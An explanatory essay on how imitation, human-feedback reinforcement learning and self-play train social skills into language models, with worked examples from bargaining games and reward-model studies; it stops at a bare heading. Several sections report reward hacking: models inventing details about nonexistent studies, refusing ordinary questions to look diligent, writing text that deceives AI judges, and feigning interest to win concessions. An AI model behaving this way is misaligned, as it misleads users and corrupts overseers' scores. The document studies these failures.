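# Imitation, human feedback and self-play as sources of social skill in AI models

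## Training signals, games and social skill

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. Much of what people want from these models requires social skill, such as working out what a user believes and wants, arguing a case, or reaching an agreement with someone who has different interests. Developers rarely program these skills by hand. Any that appear come from training, in which a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters) to bring its output closer to some target.

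That target can come from several places. A model can copy what people have written, receive higher scores for output that people like, or play games against copies of itself and be scored on the result. The question is which social skills each kind of training produces, and with what side effects. For instance, a model that has learned to win people's approval may have learned to flatter them.

### Learning from text

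A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The model generates a whole reply by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models.

The first stage of training works by penalty. At each position in a real text, the computer takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes minus its logarithm. Adding these up over the text gives the loss:

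L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula appears in this form in *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no other training.

Suppose a story contains the words "Maria hid the letter so that her brother would not find it". A model's loss on the word "find" is 0.69 if it gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The loss depends only on this probability, but people's motives shape what they write and what their characters do, so a model that has learned some regularities about motives will usually predict the next word better than one that has not. A base model could acquire social knowledge this way without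 any social task in its training.

A base model makes a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with another question, since lists of questions are common in written text. Developers therefore train it next on example conversations in which the assistant replies well. Papers call this supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning, though demonstration fine-tuning is a more descriptive name. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the loss is the same as before, but developers usually count only the assistant's tokens, so the model practises only the assistant's replies. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is also lower, typically 0.00001 compared with 0.0003 in the first stage.

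The amount of data is modest too. One to ten thousand good examples can be enough for a narrow purpose, and about a million prompts are enough for a general assistant. People wrote the early datasets. Lambert reports that other language models now write most of the example replies, and that human writers are still needed mainly for unusual or specialised work such as medicine and law. A model trained by imitation therefore often learns human manners indirectly, from another model's replies.

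### Learning from scores

Copying requires that somebody produce the good example first. Reinforcement learning drops this requirement. The model writes its own replies, a judge of some kind scores them, and the computer changes the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the method in one line, which for a whole reply becomes:

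Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

The prompt is x, the reply is y, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that reply. Δθ is the change in the model's parameters. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that makes the reply more likely, and Ψ is a score for how good the reply was. The parameters move in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Researchers call this a policy gradient because a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the model is the policy.

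One way to compute Ψ is to compare each reply's score with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four replies, which score 2, 3, 5 and 6. The reply that scores 6 is 2.67 above the average of the other three (3.33), so its probability goes up. The reply that scores 2 is 2.67 below the average of the others (4.67), so its probability goes down. Over many thousands of batches, these small changes add up to a change in behaviour.

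Many people associate reinforcement learning with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and so with competition. The formula has no opponent in it. Ψ may come from a rater's opinion of a poem just as well as from the result of a match. (The comparison between the four replies above is only bookkeeping. They all come from the same model, and none of them was written to beat the others.)

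Training a model on human approval requires scoring far more replies than people could read. Developers therefore use a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score a reply. They build it from comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one, and the computer then has to turn many such choices into a score for each reply.

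The standard tool for this is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 therefore wins against an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network produces numbers that may also be negative, so the strengths are written as exponentials of scores a and b:

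P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives the second form, which contains only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the result. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%.

For each pair of replies that a rater has judged, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen reply two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below, in which case training adjusts the parameters to correct the order. The reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number.

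Lambert is sceptical that a single score can capture human preferences. Preferences depend on how the question is framed, change during labelling, and can be circular. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. The score also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, so a reply's pleasantness can make up for its inaccuracy. Developers who train on human feedback usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the model from over-optimising it. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from their values before this stage of training.

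Some tasks need no rater. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program compares the answer with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For a prompt that requests code for the Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and checks that the tenth is 55, a test that many different solutions could pass. A reward that a program computes with no human or opponent involved is called a verifiable reward in the papers and a checkable reward here. The update rule is the same as with human feedback, and only the source of the score differs. Lambert adds that developers now mix several sources of reward in one training run, so the division between them is mostly for teaching. Checkable rewards have driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming. Their use for social skill is less obvious, since few social problems have an answer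 that a program can check.

### Games and payoffs

A program can also work out who won a game of chess, but that score depends on what another player did. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such situations. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. The most famous one is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoff of the row player first in each cell:

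| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two robbers held in separate cells. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor invites each robber to confess, which counts as defecting, while staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. The exact numbers in the table don't matter as long as they keep this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (3), the reward for joint cooperation (2), the punishment for joint defection (1) and the payoff for cooperating alone (0).

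If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point either way, and the same holds for the column player. But if both defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by both cooperating.

Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which means that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone. A model that plays single rounds of this game and is rewarded with its own payoff earns one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does, so reinforcement learning will tend to make it defect. Repeated play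 changes the incentives, because a player can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

Games differ in how much the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same amount and the only difficulty is coordinating, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. Most of social life lies between these extremes, in what game theorists call mixed-motive games. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both gain if the sale goes through, but they disagree about the price.

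The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Larger groups face social dilemmas too. Suppose a well would give every villager a benefit worth 5, but only if enough of them pay 2 towards it. Those who pay gain 3 and those who let the others pay gain 5, so each is tempted not to pay, but if nobody pays there is no well.

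Self-play, in which a model trains with current or past copies of itself, can use any of these games. The payoffs determine which behavior is rewarded, so self-play is no more inherently competitive than reinforcement learning.

### Measuring three social skills

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. Psychologists usually test it with stories about false beliefs. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version of the Sally–Anne task in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out of the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The test-taker has to say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. Someone who answers "under the couch" and then "on the table" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. A related task uses misleading containers, such as a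 bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn.

Language models have taken false-belief tests since about 2022, with results that are hard to interpret. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved 75% of a set of these tests, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman found that models of the time failed after small changes to the stories that should not confuse a person. Hu and colleagues think researchers on the two sides are partly measuring different things: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare the problem to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would pass, but this would not show that it recognised itself. Similarly,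 a language model that has seen thousands of Sally–Anne stories could pass by matching a familiar pattern, without working out what Sally believes.

In another test, the model plays a game and predicts its partner's next move before each round, and researchers count how often it is right. The count needs a baseline for comparison, because a model that always predicts cooperation will be right 90% of the time against a partner who cooperates nine times in ten, without any insight into that partner. A model may also predict well but play badly, so researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting the partner's move) from functional theory of mind (acting well on that prediction).

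Researchers usually measure persuasion by the change in people's stated opinions. People rate their agreement with a claim, say from 0 to 100, then talk with the model and rate the claim again. A control group gives the same ratings but has an unrelated conversation, or none. If the first group moves by 12 points on average and the control group by 3, the model's effect is 9 points. Without the control group, researchers would credit the model with shifts that come merely from answering the same question twice. The measure covers only what people say just afterwards, which may not last or change what they do. It also doesn't distinguish between sound evidence and invented statistics, so a model trained on it would get the same reward for either if they shifted opinion equally.

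Cooperation looks easiest to measure, because in a game like the prisoner's dilemma researchers can count the cooperative choices. A negotiation has no single move to count, so they add up the players' earnings and compare this joint payoff with the highest possible. Neither figure shows how the players divided the payoff. For example, two pairs might play ten rounds with the table above. In the first pair, the players alternate, with one cooperating while the other defects. In the second, one player always cooperates and the other always defects. Both pairs have a cooperation rate of 50% and a joint payoff of 30, but the first pair splits it 15 to 15 and the second 30 to 0, so the totals alone cannot distinguish turn-taking from exploitation.

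## Imitation, human feedback and self-play defined

A training regime is a way of training identified by the source of its learning signal, and each of the three regimes tries to make a different quantity as large as possible. With π for the model, x for the prompt and y for the text that follows, as before, and E for an average over many examples, the quantities are:

Imitation: E[log π(y | x)], where people wrote y

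Human-feedback reinforcement: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where the model wrote y and a judge gave it the score r

Self-play: E[R₁], where the model played a game against a copy of itself and R₁ is its payoff

The imitation objective is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. Because this loss is logarithmic, a model minimizes it by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 70% of writers in some situation accept an offer and 30% refuse. If the model accepts with probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A well-trained imitator therefore accepts 70% of the time, even if refusing would lead to a better outcome. If a model is instead trained to maximize a score, and refusing scores higher, its average score is highest when it always refuses.

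The term with β counteracts this by penalising drift from the starting model π₀. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the replies that the model now writes. If a reply's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, the logarithm is 3.9, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.39 points of reward each time the model writes that reply. Lambert notes that much research concerns how best to use a "KL budget", a fixed allowance of drift.

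*Search Self-play* (2025) describes self-play for language models as giving one model several roles and updating it on outcomes determined by a game's rules. The update can take various forms. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 500 games per round. They generally kept the dialogues with above-average payoffs and trained the model to imitate them. Each update used the imitation formula, but this is self-play because the payoffs determined which dialogues the model copied.

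### What each signal contains about people

Human text contains far more information about people than any score. The transcript of one negotiation records what someone asked for, how they worded a refusal, when they conceded and which words they misspelled. Imitation gives every token equal weight, so the model learns to misspell as well as to bargain.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, explain the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning by the information each provides. A demonstration comes without a score, so nothing marks the parts that made it good. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per reply, but that bit is only about success. To test this idea, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning,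 and to 83% with imitation. This is only indirect evidence about social skill, because a program can check an arithmetic answer, while a rater's opinion of a social reply is a much less reliable sign of success.

When a rater picks the better of two replies, the choice carries at most one bit of information, and the data don't include the rater's reasons. In a bargaining game between two copies of a model, a whole-number final score from 0 to 10 carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. None of that information comes from a person, since the score depends on the rules and on what the two copies did. A model in self-play can therefore draw on what it had already learned about people and on what the designer built into the rules, but the games add no new evidence about how people behave.

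### Why reinforcement learning need not be competitive

Training methods differ in where the signal comes from, who else acts during training, and how the parties' payoffs relate. Equating reinforcement learning with competition confuses these three questions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is usually the only participant that acts. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the episode ends as soon as the reward model has scored the reply, and the reply has no effect on the next prompt. The people whose choices shaped the reward model never respond to the model being trained, and they receive no score of their own.

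Self-play adds another player, and the players may compete or cooperate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) separates competitive games such as poker from cooperative methods, in which a model may propose problems in one role, solve them in another and verify the answers in a third. *Self-Harmony* (2025) uses two roles, a Solver that answers a problem and a Reframer that rewords it. A correct answer should stay the same when the problem is reworded, so the two roles work towards the same result.

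| Training | Source of the signal | Who else acts | How the payoffs relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human text | Nobody | No payoffs |
| Human-feedback reinforcement | A judge's score | Usually nobody | No second player |
| Self-play at chess | The rules of chess | A copy | Opposed |
| Solver and Reframer | Answers that survive rewording | The same model in another role | Shared |
| Self-play at bargaining, each for itself | Points | A copy | Partly opposed |

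The history of the field probably explains much of the confusion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that many of the best-known multi-agent results came from games of pure conflict: backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. It also gives a rough citation count, based on sorting papers by keyword. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

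Two-player zero-sum games attract researchers because a computer can solve them efficiently, and the solution comes with a guarantee about the worst case. But such games are unusual. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues note that in the overwhelming majority of these, the players have some interest in common.

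### Two meanings of "optimizing against"

Lambert writes of a model "optimized against the reward model", a standard phrase that can mislead. It means only that the reward model supplies the scores, whereas a chess program optimized against an opponent learns to make the opponent lose. The people behind a reward model want good replies, and they gain when the trained model gives them. Dafoe and colleagues class a person and an AI system that has the goals the person intended as a case of pure common interest. Training can still harm the person, because it raises a score that contains errors.

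In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give three replies to a prompt. One is sound, one is mediocre, and one is poor but sounds authoritative. The judge's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 if the reply sounds authoritative. The exact solution to the human-feedback objective is to multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(score / β) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

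| Reply | True quality | Judge's score | Probability at the start | Probability with β = 0.1 | Probability with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Poor but authoritative | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |

With the moderate penalty (β = 0.1), average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because the judge correctly scores the sound reply above the mediocre one. With the weak penalty (β = 0.02), quality falls to 0.47. The average score rises throughout, from 0.45 to 0.53 and then 0.63, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in experiments, where optimizing an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a better one.

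Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in reward score reflects better quality. They trained small language models on the scores of small reward models, and used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. By that standard, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score did not reflect better quality. Quality levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to the drift penalty.

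The errors that the models exploited depended on which reward model scored them. Neither reward model in this part of the study could detect whether a statement was true, but one gave high scores to confident detail. Models trained on its scores invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95%. The other gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained on its scores left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up.

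In self-play, if one copy of a model finds a weakness in the other, further training tends to remove it, because the other copy is training too. A reward model often stays fixed while the language model trains on its scores, so the language model can keep exploiting its errors until the developers collect new judgements. Making the reward model more accurate leaves fewer errors to exploit and serves the user better. Training against a stronger opponent produces a stronger competitor, which may or may not benefit anyone else, depending on the game.

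### One negotiation under three payoff rules

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a bargaining game in which two players exchange messages to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

Liao and colleagues changed the rewards in this game with a single number, λ. If the first player's items are worth X to that player and the second player's items are worth Y to theirs, the first player's reward is

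R₁ = X + λY

and the second player's is Y + λX. With λ = 1 the players have identical interests, with λ = 0 each cares only about their own points, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

Two players divide a pool of one book, two hats and three balls. Player A values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Player B values the book at 1, the hats at nothing and each ball at 3. In Deal 1, A takes the book and both hats and B takes the balls, so X = 10 and Y = 9. In Deal 2, A also takes one of the balls, so X = 10 and Y = 6.

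| λ | A's reward, Deal 1 | A's reward, Deal 2 | B's reward, Deal 1 | B's reward, Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

Taking the extra ball gains A nothing and makes B lose 3 points. At λ = 1, B's loss lowers A's reward too, so A leaves the ball. At λ = −1, the loss raises A's reward, so A takes the ball despite having no use for it. At λ = 0, A's reward is the same either way. Even a very small concern for B would make A leave the ball, since with λ = 0.01 A's reward is 10.09 for leaving it and 10.06 for taking it.

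Strict competition also gives B a reason to refuse both deals, since both are worth less to B than walking away, which is worth 0. At λ = −1, whatever one player gains, the other loses, so any uneven deal gives one of them a reason to refuse. Two good players would have nothing to gain from trading, even though Deal 1 would give them 19 points between them, the most the rules allow.

Ordinary self-interest can produce unfriendly tactics too. At λ = 0, A might demand the balls at first and then give them up in exchange for the book. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which models that pursued points feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could "compromise" on it later. At λ = 0, the false demand is a means to more points, and a player would drop it if it didn't help. At λ = −1, by contrast, B's loss is itself worth points to A.

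### What human examples and ratings would reinforce

The imitation objective contains neither X nor Y. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between paid workers, of which 80.1% ended in agreement, with an average score of 6.0. Training a model to imitate them raises the probability of every message a person wrote, whether that person scored 10 or 2. If most people in A's position left the balls to B, the model would usually do so too.

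Lewis and colleagues found that their imitators wrote fluently but were "overly willing to compromise". They averaged 4.7 points against human partners, who averaged 5.8. This may be partly because there are few ways to word an acceptance and many ways to word a counter-offer. The probability of a counter-offer is divided among all those wordings, so a plain acceptance can be the most likely single message even when a counter-offer would earn more.

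The result also depends on whose text the model imitates. A base model imitates the whole range of its training text, so in the bargaining game it might continue the conversation like a market trader, a character in a novel or a lawyer in a divorce case.

Demonstration fine-tuning narrows this range to examples that somebody chose. A developer who kept only the dialogues of players who scored at least 8 would probably get a hard bargainer, and one who kept only even splits would probably get a milder one, even though both used the same formula. The developer exercises judgement by choosing the examples, before the model has written anything. Demonstrations don't show the model that one of its own replies was bad, as a low score for that reply would.

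Human ratings depend heavily on who the rater is. B would probably rate Deal 1 higher, since B earns 9 points from it and only 6 from Deal 2. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence about partners as raters in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*. They trained six agents for the same game, some on their own points alone and some on a "fair" reward, which is their own points minus three quarters of the gap between the two players' points. Under the fair reward, Deal 1 is worth 9.25 to A and Deal 2 is worth 7. After about 100 conversations with each agent, people were more satisfied with the fair agents' deals and liked those agents more, at least partly because they had earned more points from them.

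Training on such ratings would push a model away from selfish play, but it might push too far, because a partner's approval is closer to a reward of Y than to a reward of X + Y. B would do even better with the book as well as the balls, but that split gives B 10 points and A 6, which lowers the total from 19 to 16.

If A is bargaining for a client and the client does the rating, both deals are worth 10 points to the client, who may well decide by how the conversation reads. A pleasant negotiator does not always get a good result. In the simulated low-stakes negotiations of *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), greater agreeableness improved most measures of the conversation but moderately reduced negotiation points. In the accompanying study with people, users rated a warmer AI more favorably.

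### The failure that each objective predicts

A model trained by imitation is likely to repeat people's mistakes about as often as people make them, because nothing in its objective favours the better move over the more common one. It is also likely to do badly in situations that its examples rarely cover. Four in five of the human negotiations ended in a deal, so a model trained on them has few examples of walking away to learn from.

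Reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably fail where the judge cannot check the result. A client who sees the transcript but not B's private values cannot know whether A got the best available deal. If the model writes that no better deal was possible, and clients like to hear that, training will reinforce the claim whether or not it is true.

Self-play should produce skill that works better with a copy of the model than with people. Lewis and colleagues trained a model to maximise its own points against a frozen copy of their imitator. It beat that copy by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0, and people often preferred no deal to giving in. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the frozen copy, which had learned from negotiations that mostly ended in agreement and would accept very bad offers. Lewis and colleagues froze the copy because the two models drifted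 away from human language when both were allowed to learn.

Copies of a model can also settle on private conventions. In the zero-sum version of the game, Liao and colleagues found that the model learned to submit the other player's share at the end instead of its own. Two copies that both do this still reach a valid deal, because their submissions add up to the whole pool. But when the model plays a person who submits their own share, both submissions list the person's items and neither side gets any points.

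## Training methods that mix the three

Many training methods combine parts of imitation, human feedback and self-play, and their names can be misleading. Three questions help classify them: where the score comes from, who else acts during training, and how the parties' payoffs relate.

### An AlphaZero that plays only people

In a comment on Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responded to a reader who had compared bringing up children to training a language model on text and then on human feedback. Byrnes objected that children learn from rewards that evolution built into their brains, and that parents and friends are only characters in the environment where this learning happens. As an analogy, he imagined a variant of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In his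 variant, a developer hires Go players of every level, including complete beginners, and trains AlphaZero only on games against them.

People would take part in every game, and their moves would affect what the program learned. But the program would be rewarded for winning, so it would not learn to imitate people or do what they want. A winning move would earn the same reward even if no person would play it. Byrnes expected the program to find and exploit weaknesses in people's play, sometimes with strategies they would never have thought of.

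A commenter asked how this was very different from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model also learns from how people react. Byrnes replied that raters can steer a model easily by giving the higher mark to the output that contains more of the behaviour they want. The Go players could only wait for the behaviour and then lose on purpose. If the program had a 50% chance of winning when they did so, its expected reward would rise by 0.5, but if it already had a 98% chance, the rise would be only 0.02. The players would also have to decide how badly to play when the program only came close to the desired behaviour. If they wanted a cautious style over a whole game, it is hard to say when they should start losing.

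The reply is convincing for Go, where the rules fix the score. If the players instead rated the program after each game and their ratings were the reward, they would be both opponents and judges, and could easily steer it. Their ability to steer it depends on whether their approval determines the score. In Byrnes's version it doesn't, so the program fits none of the three regimes. It also differs from self-play because every game would provide new evidence about how people play. For example, a bargaining program trained this way would learn where people give in.

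### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Despite its name, SPO learns from raters. It was designed partly to handle cyclic preferences, such as when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model must give each reply a single score, so chance variation in the data may decide which one scores highest. Training then makes the model write that reply almost every time, even though two of the three raters prefer the same alternative.

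SPO doesn't use a reward model. The language model writes several replies to a prompt, and a rater, or a model trained to predict raters' choices, compares them in pairs. Each reply's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. For example, the model might currently write A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. If a comparison between identical replies counts as half a win, A wins 50% of its comparisons, B 43% and C 57%, so training makes C more likely. If C became too common, B would start to win most often. Averaged over training, the replies approach a third each, and with those shares every reply wins half its comparisons.

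This mixture is the minimax winner, the π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The minimax winner is a mixture of replies that no other mixture can beat more than half the time. One always exists, and if raters agree on a single best reply, it is that reply.

The formula describes a zero-sum game between two models that each try to write the preferred reply. Because the game is symmetrical, two models that start out identical would make the same updates, so Swamy and colleagues could prove that comparing one model with itself is enough. "Self-play" here means only this comparison. The copies never exchange messages, and neither can make the other's reply worse, as debaters can when they answer each other. A reply can win only by pleasing the rater more. SPO is therefore a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it rewards a confident invention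 over an honest "I don't know" if raters prefer the invention.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When preferences were circular, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while the reward-model method typically settled on one option. When the researchers flipped some of the preferences at random, SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, perhaps because a reward model averages out noise.

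Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method for language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their judge was a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Training on its choices raised a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by over 11 points, to 28.5%, on a standard test of answer quality. A later refinement, *S-SPPO* (2026), also accounts for how similar in meaning the winning and losing replies are.

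### Imitating one's own best games

In filtered self-play, a model learns to imitate its own above-average games. Liao and colleagues used this method in their bargaining experiments. Each game produced two training examples, one from each player's side, with that player's reward attached. They repeated the cycle of playing, filtering and fine-tuning for up to ten rounds.

Training a model to imitate only its high-scoring dialogues is close to reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that the updates in imitation and reinforcement learning differ only in who wrote the text and whether a reward multiplies the update. If four dialogues earn 0, 4, 6 and 10 points, a filter that keeps the last two gives each of them a weight of 1 and ignores the others. A policy gradient that subtracts the average score of 5 gives the four dialogues weights of −5, −1, 1 and 5.

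The filter ignores the difference between a good deal and an excellent one, and never directly discourages a bad one. In return, training is more stable. Training against bad examples pushes their probabilities towards 0, where the logarithm of a probability falls without limit, and pursuing it can ruin the model. Good examples don't carry this risk because a probability can't rise above 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats fine-tuning on only the good examples as a way to avoid the problem.

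A model learns different things from the filter depending on how good it already is. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games and averaged 0.4 points when each player kept its own points. Any dialogue worth a single point was above average, so in the first round the model must have learned mainly to reach a deal at all. After ten rounds it reached one in 96.4% of games, but Liao and colleagues saw little sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. In the zero-sum version, so few games had a positive score that they also kept games with a score of zero if the players had reached a valid agreement, which meant the filter did not select for points alone.

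The same filter works on human text. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 negotiations between people, leaving out any with a score of zero. This amounts to one round of filtering. In filtered self-play, each new batch comes from the improved model, so the examples can become very different from anything a person wrote.

### AI judges and simulated users

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that scores output in place of a person. It learns its standards from human text and usually from human ratings, so its scores reflect human judgement indirectly, with added errors. A model that learns to exploit one judge's errors may get inflated scores from other judges too.

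In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained language models on the smaller judges' scores. When the small judges gave a score straight away, their scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell, as usual. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the large model's scores rose as well.

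When the researchers read the output, they found that the language models had learned to write text that deceived the judges. The text also deceived the large model, which had never scored them during training, and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, one small trained model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning judges produced this result only if they had learned from the large model's written reasoning, so they probably copied its blind spots along with its standards. A developer who checks one AI judge's scores with another may therefore miss the problem.

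A flaw in a judge has no effect until the model produces an answer that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often it already produced a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. A judge might accept one kind of bad answer 90% of the time and another 60%. If the model writes the first in 1 reply per 1,000 and the second in 3, then 10,000 replies bring 9 rewards for the first and 18 for the second, so the second should spread first. In the study's main runs, models exploited a flaw in 12 cases. The product correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only 6. Lyu and colleagues had planted the bad answers in the models beforehand because their small model hardly ever produced them by itself, so the experiment doesn't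 show how common such exploitation is in practice.

Simulated users act as the model's conversation partners. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes users ranging from cooperative customers to vague or emotional ones, and rewards ranging from task success to special reward models for the user's reactions. In some methods, the simulated user also does the rating, so its weaknesses affect both the conversation and the score.

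In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) separated the simulated user from the judge. Two AI judges scored every conversation, and only the simulated user varied. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the instructed simulator won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, no better than chance, even though its scores had risen in training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

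Role-playing models are probably too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 49.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages, and that 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. An assistant trained with such simulated customers gets little practice with curt ones. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, a larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. The assistant itself learned from scores, but the useful evidence about people came from the simulator's imitation of them.

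### A fixed opponent

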